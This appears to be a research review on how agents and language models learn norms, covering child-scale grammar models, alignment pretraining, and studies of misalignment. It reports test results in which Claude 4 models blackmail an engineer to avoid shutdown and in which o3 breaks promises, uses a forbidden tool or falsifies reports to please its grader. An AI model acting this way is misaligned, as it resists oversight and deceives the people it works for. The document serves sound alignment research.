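Vinitsky and colleagues tested other parts of the design in the cleaning game. Agents that learned only from punishments they saw themselves did worse than agents that knew about all of them, but still better than agents without the motive. The timing of the classifier's learning mattered more. They normally stopped it from learning after 50 million steps. When they let it continue, the group's earnings rose early and then fell quickly, possibly because once agents stop misbehaving, the classifier gets no more examples of misbehaviour and forgets what the group used to punish. Sripada and Stich's store of rules would prevent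 this forgetting. Some protection for earlier learning seems to help, at least in this type of network.

### Agents that assume there are norms to find

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built much more into their learner in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*. It started with a list of 68 possible norms, such as a ban on taking apples from someone else's territory and a duty to clean the river once it was more than 30% dirty. It assumed that everyone followed the same norms while otherwise pursuing their own interests, and it could predict what a selfish agent would do because it had a reasonably accurate model of how its world worked. It also had a built-in penalty for breaking any norm it believed in.

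These assumptions let it learn from very little. Suppose a selfish agent would take a nearby apple 80% of the time, and an agent that thinks this is forbidden would take it 5% of the time. (These figures are invented.) Each time an agent leaves the apple alone, the odds that there is a ban rise by a factor of 0.95/0.20, or 4.75. A learner that began by giving the ban a 5% chance would, after four such events, put the odds at

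$$\frac{0.05}{0.95} \times 4.75^4 \approx 27$$

or 27 to 1, which is a probability of 96%. The four agents needn't be the same one, because the learner assumes that a ban for one is a ban for all.

In the main test, a learner watched three experienced agents that followed five norms. Within 300 steps, it became at least 95% confident of 83% of those norms, on average over 13 runs. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan contrast this with the millions of steps that earlier agents needed to learn norms from rewards and punishments. But those agents also had to learn how their world worked, so the contrast doesn't show how much the assumption of shared norms contributed. A fairer control would be a learner with the same list and planning ability that assumed each agent had its own rules, but none of the experiments included one.

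The learner also inferred norms that didn't exist. Only 32% of the norms it inferred were real. Because the cleaners kept the river fairly clean, no one walked around while it was more than 55% dirty, and the learner concluded that walking around at such times was forbidden. Other false norms were near-copies of real ones with a different threshold. The three-year-olds who inferred a rule from a single act also assumed too readily that a rule existed. The learner made the opposite mistake about farmers' duty to pay cleaners in apples. Farmers had trouble catching the cleaners, and the learner treated their failures to pay as evidence against the duty, giving it only a 40% chance of being real after 300 steps.

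In another experiment, new agents replaced old ones as they "died". Bans survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, but duties disappeared even when agents lived for 600 steps. Each duty applied to one role, so a newcomer had only one other agent to learn it from. Three agents that began with no norms also developed shared norms without any punishment, though many were pointless.

In all three studies, the simulator gave the agents information that a child has to work out. It coloured the offenders, recorded which actions counted as punishment, or supplied a list of norms that a program could check. This avoids the symbol-grounding problem that Byrnes and Turner think any built-in social motive must overcome. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that real signals are less clear, since a driver may honk to scold someone or to warn them. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest using a language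 model to judge whether behaviour complies with a norm stated in words. That might work, but it would bring back the human priors in text that these simulations leave out.

### Grammar from a child's share of words

The closest experiments with language models concern grammar. They start by closing the gap between how much language children hear and how much models are trained on. Children hear between 100,000 and 1 million words a month, according to Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, and at most about 30 to 40 million by the age of three. Developers routinely train language models on trillions of words, and one trillion is at least 25,000 times what a three-year-old has heard.

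Models can learn some things without huge amounts of training data. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) reports that, on a grammar test with a simple vocabulary, a small model trained on 5 million words of speech to children matched a much larger model trained on 30 billion words. Other comparisons have been less favourable to child-directed speech.

*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* trained models on 10 million to 100 million words of transcribed speech and simple writing. One of the disputed rules it tested is that "herself" must refer to the girl in "the boy said the girl likes herself". A model passed if it assigned a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in each pair, so guessing would score 50%. The table compares transformers with children in earlier studies.

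| | 10 million words | 50 million | 100 million | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forming yes/no questions | 55% | 54% | 52% | 80% (ages 4½ to 6) |
| Words like "herself" | 53% | 62% | 73% | 89% (ages 6 to 6½) |

The children did different tasks, such as acting out sentences, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. But more text barely helped the models with questions, and even with 100 million words they were still far from perfect on "herself". Removing every sentence that directly demonstrated the disputed rules had no consistent effect, so the models must have relied on indirect evidence.

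The experimenters added their three biases to a model trained on 10 million words. The weakest was a short first phase of training on nested brackets, which could bias the model toward nested structures. The strongest used a separate program's grammatical analysis of each sentence to guide the model's attention. The third made the model give more weight to nearby words at first, then gradually relaxed this to imitate the growth of a child's memory.

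The structural bias gave the best results on broad grammar tests, but on the disputed constructions the differences were smaller and depended on the rule. The structural bias helped with questions and with "herself", while brackets and the memory limit together helped with rules about which phrases a question word can move out of. A bias that makes a learner better overall may therefore do little for the skill that seemed to require it. The same could be true of norms, so a designer who added a general social bias would need to test it on each kind of norm-following.

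### Children get more out of each new word

Part of children's advantage may be that they become better learners as they go. Frank analysed parents' reports of which words 1,841 children could say, in English, Norwegian and Japanese. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word grow with age $t$ as

$$\text{odds} \propto t^{\kappa}$$

If $\kappa$ is 1, every month of experience adds the same amount. If it is above 1, later experience counts for more. Between 16 and 20 months, a child's total experience grows by a quarter, so with $\kappa = 1$ the odds would rise by a quarter. The estimates for children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3, and at even the lowest of these, the odds would rise about elevenfold.

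Frank also trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children. The models' values of $\kappa$ clustered around 1, which means constant returns. The children's acceleration could come from maturing memory and faster processing, or from using what they already know to learn more. Parents' reports also reflect how well a child pronounces words as well as how many she knows. Constant returns may not be inevitable for machines, since Bencomo and colleagues' meta-learned networks could pick up a new concept in a single training step.

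This matters for arguments about norm learning that rely on how much children hear. If a child also learns how to learn rules, her hundredth correction may teach her far more than her first, and a modest number of corrections could be enough. Ayars and Nichols's participants did something like this when they interpreted a new rule in light of three earlier ones. A child-scale model might also fail to learn norms because it doesn't get better at learning, rather than because it lacks a mechanism for norms.

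### What a norm experiment would look like

Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026) provide a useful template in *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*. They took 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) from Wikipedia and broke up every phrase in which a noun had two or more modifiers of the kinds they were studying, so models trained on this text never saw a phrase like "two fluffy dogs". The models still preferred the normal order to orders like "fluffy two dogs" in 70% to 76% of cases.

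A version of these experiments for norms could start with about 30 million words of the talk and stories that a three-year-old hears. One model would train on all of it. A second would train on a copy without commentary such as "you have to share" or "that's not allowed", but with people's reactions left in, such as a father frowning at a boy who keeps his cap on. A third would train on a copy without the commentary or the reactions. Each model would then read about a few people getting into trouble under an invented rule and predict whether a new act would also cause trouble. The experimenters could also measure compliance by letting each model control a character in a text game who can follow or break the rule.

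Cacioli (2026), in *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, trained small transformers on invented nouns that each went with a particular shape, to see whether they would learn that shape matters in general. The models scored perfectly on the trained nouns but 50% to 52% on new ones. However, the test seems to have depended on knowing which shape went with a noun the models had never seen, which any learner could only guess.

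Heyes's theory suggests that removing commentary should harm a model's judgments about what is allowed more than its predictions of how people will react. Nativists should expect all three models to have trouble telling requirements from habits, and a bias designed for norms to help more than a general one. Researchers could test this by adding biases one at a time, as in the grammar study. They could also add rewards from a simulated parent. *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?* (2026) does this with reinforcement learning, but to study grammar. Work on child-scale models has mostly concerned grammar, vocabulary and general knowledge, and there is no well-known equivalent for norms. Developers have changed the training text about good and bad behaviour for much larger models, but those models train on far more language than any child encounters.

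Filtering the text would be the hardest part. A program can find nearly every noun with two modifiers, but approval and disapproval also appear in words such as "naughty" and "kind", and in who apologises to whom. If the models failed, it might be because transcripts leave out the facial expressions and tones of voice that go with a real correction. Success would be easier to interpret, because it would show that a general learner can learn this much from the number of words a child hears.

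## Instilling norms at different stages of training

The berry-eating agents had a social bias built into their rewards. Developers of language models can instead keep a general learner and choose its training so that it starts each new stage already inclined to behave well.

### What a model reads about AI

In 2023, Tomasz Korbak and colleagues proposed building human preferences into pretraining instead of adding them later. Their most successful method labelled passages of the training text as good or bad, so the model still learned from the bad passages but also learned to tell them from the good ones. After training, they gave the model the "good" label and had it generate text from there.

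Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, studied the more specific influence of pretraining text about AI. This text includes science fiction about murderous computers and research papers about how AI might deceive people. A base model told that it is an AI assistant has to predict what such a character would do, and these examples help form what Tice and colleagues call its alignment prior.

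One study compared four base models, each with 6.9 billion parameters and trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary web text. The second was trained on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI and of hostile non-human minds, about 9% of the total. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% extra documents, written by language models, about AIs facing high-stakes decisions. The AIs behaved badly in one set of these documents and well in the other, where they often considered the bad option before rejecting it.

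Each test question described a dilemma and offered two actions. In one dilemma, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The extra documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. Tice and colleagues held back another 1,503 questions, based on textbooks, and wrote no documents to match them. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

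| What the model read | Questions with matching documents | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The drop from 40% to 6% matters more than the drop from 45% to 9%, because only the latter was on dilemmas the model had read about, in an average of about 2,800 documents each. The model evidently learned something more general than the answers to those dilemmas. But Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions, so they may share a style that helped the model spot the "good" answer.

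A model guessing at random would choose the misaligned action 50% of the time. The ordinary model's 45% is therefore close to no preference, and the 51% for the model trained on text about bad AIs might reflect no preference at all. These figures are weak evidence that stories about bad AIs make models misaligned. The filtered model's 31% is further from chance. It suggests that human writing already inclines a model towards decent choices when little of that writing is about AI, although a model trained on little text about AI may also just fail to identify what an AI would gain by misbehaving.

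Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, which included more than two million example conversations, but this didn't erase the difference. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs. Even the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs ended up better aligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target.

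Developers can use this method without retraining a model from scratch. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of base training gave most of the benefit. After post-training, a model trained on the documents throughout base training chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for one trained on them only in the last 1%. Adding the documents lowered the models' scores on general tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

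The experiment has major limitations, which Tice and colleagues acknowledge. The models chose between written actions, which is very different from taking them, and were too weak for more realistic tests. The researchers trained each version only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance. The extra documents also did not protect models from emergent misalignment, and the post-training included no reinforcement learning of the kind now used to train leading models.

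### Why models fall back on pretraining

Developers have a reason to care about the alignment prior even if post-training can cover it up, because later training can uncover it again. In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), Ji and colleagues explain this in terms of compression. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits a computer needs to store that text with the model's help, so compression shows how well the model still knows each part of its training data. Ji and colleagues found that when further training disturbs a model, its compression of each dataset changes in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. Roughly,

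$$\frac{\text{change on alignment data}}{\text{change on pretraining data}} \approx \frac{\text{size of pretraining data}}{\text{size of alignment data}}$$

Tice and colleagues trained their models on about 550 billion tokens of base data and then on 4 billion tokens of example conversations. If the relation held exactly, new training would disturb what the models learned from the conversations nearly 140 times as much as what they learned in base training.

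Ji and colleagues call this tendency elasticity, because the model behaves a little like a spring. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that in their experiments, undoing alignment was consistently easier than producing it, and more deeply aligned models reverted faster. Larger models also lost their alignment faster at first. If this holds for the biggest systems, more post-training alone won't fix a bad alignment prior.

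The amount of data can't be the only factor, though. In the experiments on AI documents, 500 million tokens late in training had nearly as much effect as 5 billion spread throughout. Ji and colleagues also didn't test their theory over a model's entire training, and the theory depends on an assumption about how the data are distributed.

A model can also fall back on pretraining without any further training, if it meets a situation that post-training didn't cover. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) say they think this happened to Anthropic's Claude 4 models. In one fictional test, a model working as an agent finds out that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed him. Nearly all their safety training had consisted of conversations, with no emails to read or tools to use. Kutasov and colleagues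 suspect that the models took the test for the opening of a dramatic story and did what AIs in such stories do.

Two results support this explanation. In a similar test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that its good behaviour was partly tied to the Claude character. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about admirable AIs before its ordinary fine-tuning, the model misbehaved much less, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

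They also considered whether rewards elsewhere in training had encouraged the bad behaviour. They think not, because models kept improving during reinforcement learning. But that experiment used only training tasks that target harmlessness, so it provides little evidence about tasks that reward a model for getting a program to work, where one would expect rewards to encourage bad behaviour.

### Teaching the reasons

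To stop Claude Sonnet 4 from blackmailing people, Kutasov and colleagues trained it on thousands of examples that showed it resisting similar temptations. This helped surprisingly little. Training worked much better when the examples also included good ethical reasoning. To produce these examples, they had a model answer with extra instructions about honesty and respect for rules, then removed the instructions before training on its answers.

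| Training examples | Tokens of training | Misaligned behaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra examples | none | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising users on their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The second and third rows make the best comparison. In both, the AI always resisted the temptation, so the difference must come from how it explained itself. (This means the explanation it wrote for the user, since the examples contained no private reasoning.)

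In the last row's examples, a user could get something they want by breaking a norm or dodging oversight, and the AI, which faces no temptation itself, gives careful advice. Yet this training worked as well as 28 times as much training on cases close to the test. It also gave the best overall score on a broader automated audit, where training on test-like cases didn't reduce misbehaviour. The benefits of training on test-like cases can fail to carry over to unfamiliar situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on such cases and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on them.

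Training a model on advice isn't enough by itself. Kutasov and colleagues first had a model rewrite each piece of advice to fit the relevant part of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When they trained on the advice without rewriting it, the rate of misalignment was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

Training models on documents about the constitution, together with fictional stories about good AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment. Models that remembered the constitution better also tended to blackmail less. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness. But the models still answered differently when asked "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?", so they had learned what Claude was supposed to believe without fully identifying as Claude.

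The success with advice shows that alignment training can carry over to new situations, but not that it usually does. Kutasov and colleagues tried many sets of examples, and most of the variants in the table either worked poorly or closely resembled the test. They conclude that demonstrations of good behaviour are often not enough. They also say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work, which makes it harder to predict how well those methods will work in new settings.

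### Models that side with the grader

Reinforcement learning can also teach good behaviour that carries over to other situations. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) mixed a small number of realistic conversations into the usual training at OpenAI and rewarded the model for traits such as honesty and openness to correction. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 other tests, including tests of deception and cheating, than a model given the same amount of reinforcement learning without these conversations. Training on health conversations alone improved the model's behaviour on subjects unrelated to health.

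The model was also harder to corrupt. When Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned it to give bad medical advice, its behaviour on other subjects declined much less than that of a comparison model. However, the comparison model in this part of the study had received no reinforcement learning, so some of the protection may come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the good traits.

High scores on so many tests are good news only if the model is honest for the right reason. A model can learn to be honest, or it can learn to work out what the grader, the automated process that scores its answers, will reward. If the grader rewards honesty, both models give the same answers and get the same scores. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking and presents a way to measure it.

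Researchers took saved versions of o3, an OpenAI model, from different points in a training run that rewarded ability and included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and fine-tuned them on thousands of invented news articles, memos and papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. In the other's, the grader rewards honesty, while the leaders want the task finished no matter what. The documents described only these preferences and not how any AI had behaved, so the models had no example to imitate.

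Each copy then faced a programming task that it could finish only with a forbidden tool, after promising a supervisor not to use it. The measure of reward-seeking is

$$\text{grader gap} = P(\text{breaks promise} \mid \text{grader wants completion}) - P(\text{breaks promise} \mid \text{grader wants honesty})$$

The gap between the two rates grew from 16 points (40% and 24%) in a version from early in training to 78 points (87% and 9%) in a late version. The late version followed the grader in both cases, even when that meant being honest against the wishes of OpenAI's leaders. The team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports a similar change in a test where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator.

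Training might have made the model more obedient to everybody, so Højmark and colleagues also set other parties against each other over harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the model sided more with the grader against users, leaders and an invented European law, while its preferences among those three changed comparatively little. The method also gave sensible results on models with known habits. For example, the average gap was 86 points in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests, compared with 33 in the original model.

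The late version of o3 broke its promise nearly as often before reading any of the documents as after reading that the grader wants completion. It may have already assumed that the grader wants this, which would be a reasonable guess after long training that rewarded finished programs.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried and failed to replicate the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training. Reward-seeking may take more reinforcement learning than Olmo had, or it may depend on something about OpenAI's training tasks. The o3 result also comes from a model without safety training, so it shows what reinforcement learning can do on its own, not how the released o3 behaves.

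If reward-seeking does develop, it may be hard to remove. Developers normally correct a bad habit by penalising it, but if a model accurately predicts what the grader rewards, they have nothing to penalise. Training it to be honest in another kind of situation might only teach it that the grader now rewards honesty there too. This also makes the 44 improved tests harder to interpret, since a skilled reward-seeker could do well on many of them. The model's resistance to harmful fine-tuning is better evidence that something deeper had changed, but Jagadeesh and colleagues didn't measure its grader gap.

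### Why a trait can spread when nobody rewards it

OpenAI presumably didn't set out to reward its model for thinking about graders. A trait can spread anyway if it often goes with success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to follow traits under natural selection. In its simplest form,

$$\text{change in the trait's frequency} = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(\text{reward},\ \text{trait})}{\text{average reward}}$$

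The numerator is the covariance, which is positive when attempts with the trait earn more reward on average than attempts without it. As an invented example, suppose a model thinks about the grader in 10% of its attempts at a task. Those attempts succeed 80% of the time and the rest 50%, and each success earns 1 point. The average reward is 0.53 and the covariance is 0.027, so one round of selection raises the trait's frequency by 0.027/0.53, or about 5 percentage points.

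Over several rounds, the same process looks like Bayes' rule, a comparison that *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* also makes. The odds that an attempt involves thinking about the grader grow by a factor of 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, in each round:

$$\text{odds after } n \text{ rounds} = \text{odds at the start} \times 1.6^{\,n}$$

Starting from 10%, the trait reaches 92% after ten rounds. If better pretraining had cut the starting frequency to 0.1%, the trait would reach only about 10% after ten rounds, but 92% after twenty. So as long as training keeps rewarding thinking about the grader, a much better prior only delays the trait, though the delay could still be valuable if training ends in time. A trait that never appears can't spread, because there are no instances of it to reward. *Trait Hitchhiking* also found this in simulations.

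The starting point matters for good traits as well. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, from the group behind the alignment pretraining experiments, describes a rich-get-richer effect, in which reinforcement learning amplifies what a model already tends to do. If honesty and flattery earn the same reward, whichever is more common at the start is reinforced more often. This may be the best argument for working on the alignment prior, because reinforcement learning often leaves several ways to succeed, and the prior can determine which one the model learns.

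In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations introduced a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. A trick for one kind of spreadsheet helps only with those spreadsheets, and the model practises it less when there are more kinds of task, whereas working out what the grader rewards helps on every task. In a toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety can make reward-seeking the dominant strategy, however low its prior probability.

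Yet Kutasov and colleagues found that more varied safety training helped. They added more complicated instructions and descriptions of tools, which the models didn't need, to ordinary conversations about harmful requests. Models then learned faster to behave well in the blackmail tests. The two findings are consistent if variety favours general strategies of every kind. Honesty and pleasing the grader are both general strategies, so variety alone can't make a model learn one rather than the other, particularly if the grader sometimes rewards a convincing lie.

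### Built in or learned

Training on documents about well-behaved AIs is hard to classify as either general learning or a built-in prior. A model learns from these documents by predicting text, just as it learns French. By Heyes's test, the result would count as learning, since the models' choices varied with what they had read, and as something like cultural learning, since the information came from others. But the resulting bias is present before post-training starts and affects what the model learns from every later example, so for a developer who starts with that base model, it is a built-in prior in every practical sense.

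Heyes's cognitive gadget is the closest match among the ideas about children, because training on advice about ethical dilemmas likewise gives a model a fairly specialised habit without any specialised machinery. Unlike an inherited mechanism, which genes rebuild in every child whatever the parents say, a bias learned from data can wear away in later training, and developers must teach it again to each model they train from scratch.

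Training on documents about norms avoids the symbol-grounding problem, which is an advantage over an inherited mechanism or a hand-written reward function. Developers don't have to locate the model's concept of honesty in its weights, because the documents use the word "honest" and the model connects them with what it has already learned.

The late version of o3 gives nativists some support. They should expect a learner without a norm-execution mechanism to follow norms only while some other motive supports them, and this model kept or broke its promise depending on what it thought the grader wanted. But its behavior depended less on the grader earlier in the same training run, when it had the same architecture. Something in the training changed it, so the lack of a norm-execution mechanism can't be the full explanation.

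The results give Heyes's theory mixed support. The theory gave some reason to doubt that a learner could get from commentary to compliance. Advising other people is a form of commentary, yet a small amount of training on it nearly eliminated blackmail by the models. However, the models had already had other training in good behaviour, which Heyes could compare to the hugs and frowns of a child's early years. The results better support her emphasis on explanation, because Claude gained more from examples that gave reasons than from examples that only showed the right act.

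The o3 experiment comes close to what Byrnes predicts for agents that learn mainly by reinforcement, because the model became more focused on whatever scored it. His explanation, that an outside grader rewards how things look, also fits a model that lies to finish a task. His view doesn't lead one to expect how much Jagadeesh and colleagues achieved with ordinary rewards and no inborn social drive. He could reply that their model might be a reward-seeker too, and measuring its grader gap would test this directly.

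The pretraining results give the most support to the view that models learn values from text, since changing only the training text greatly changed the models' choices. Shard theory can also explain the o3 result, because a model that succeeds while thinking about its grader should come to value pleasing the grader. But this makes the theory much less reassuring, because developers would have to control what a model is thinking about when it succeeds as well as what it does. The late version of o3 suggests that they can't rely on rewards for finished work to do that.
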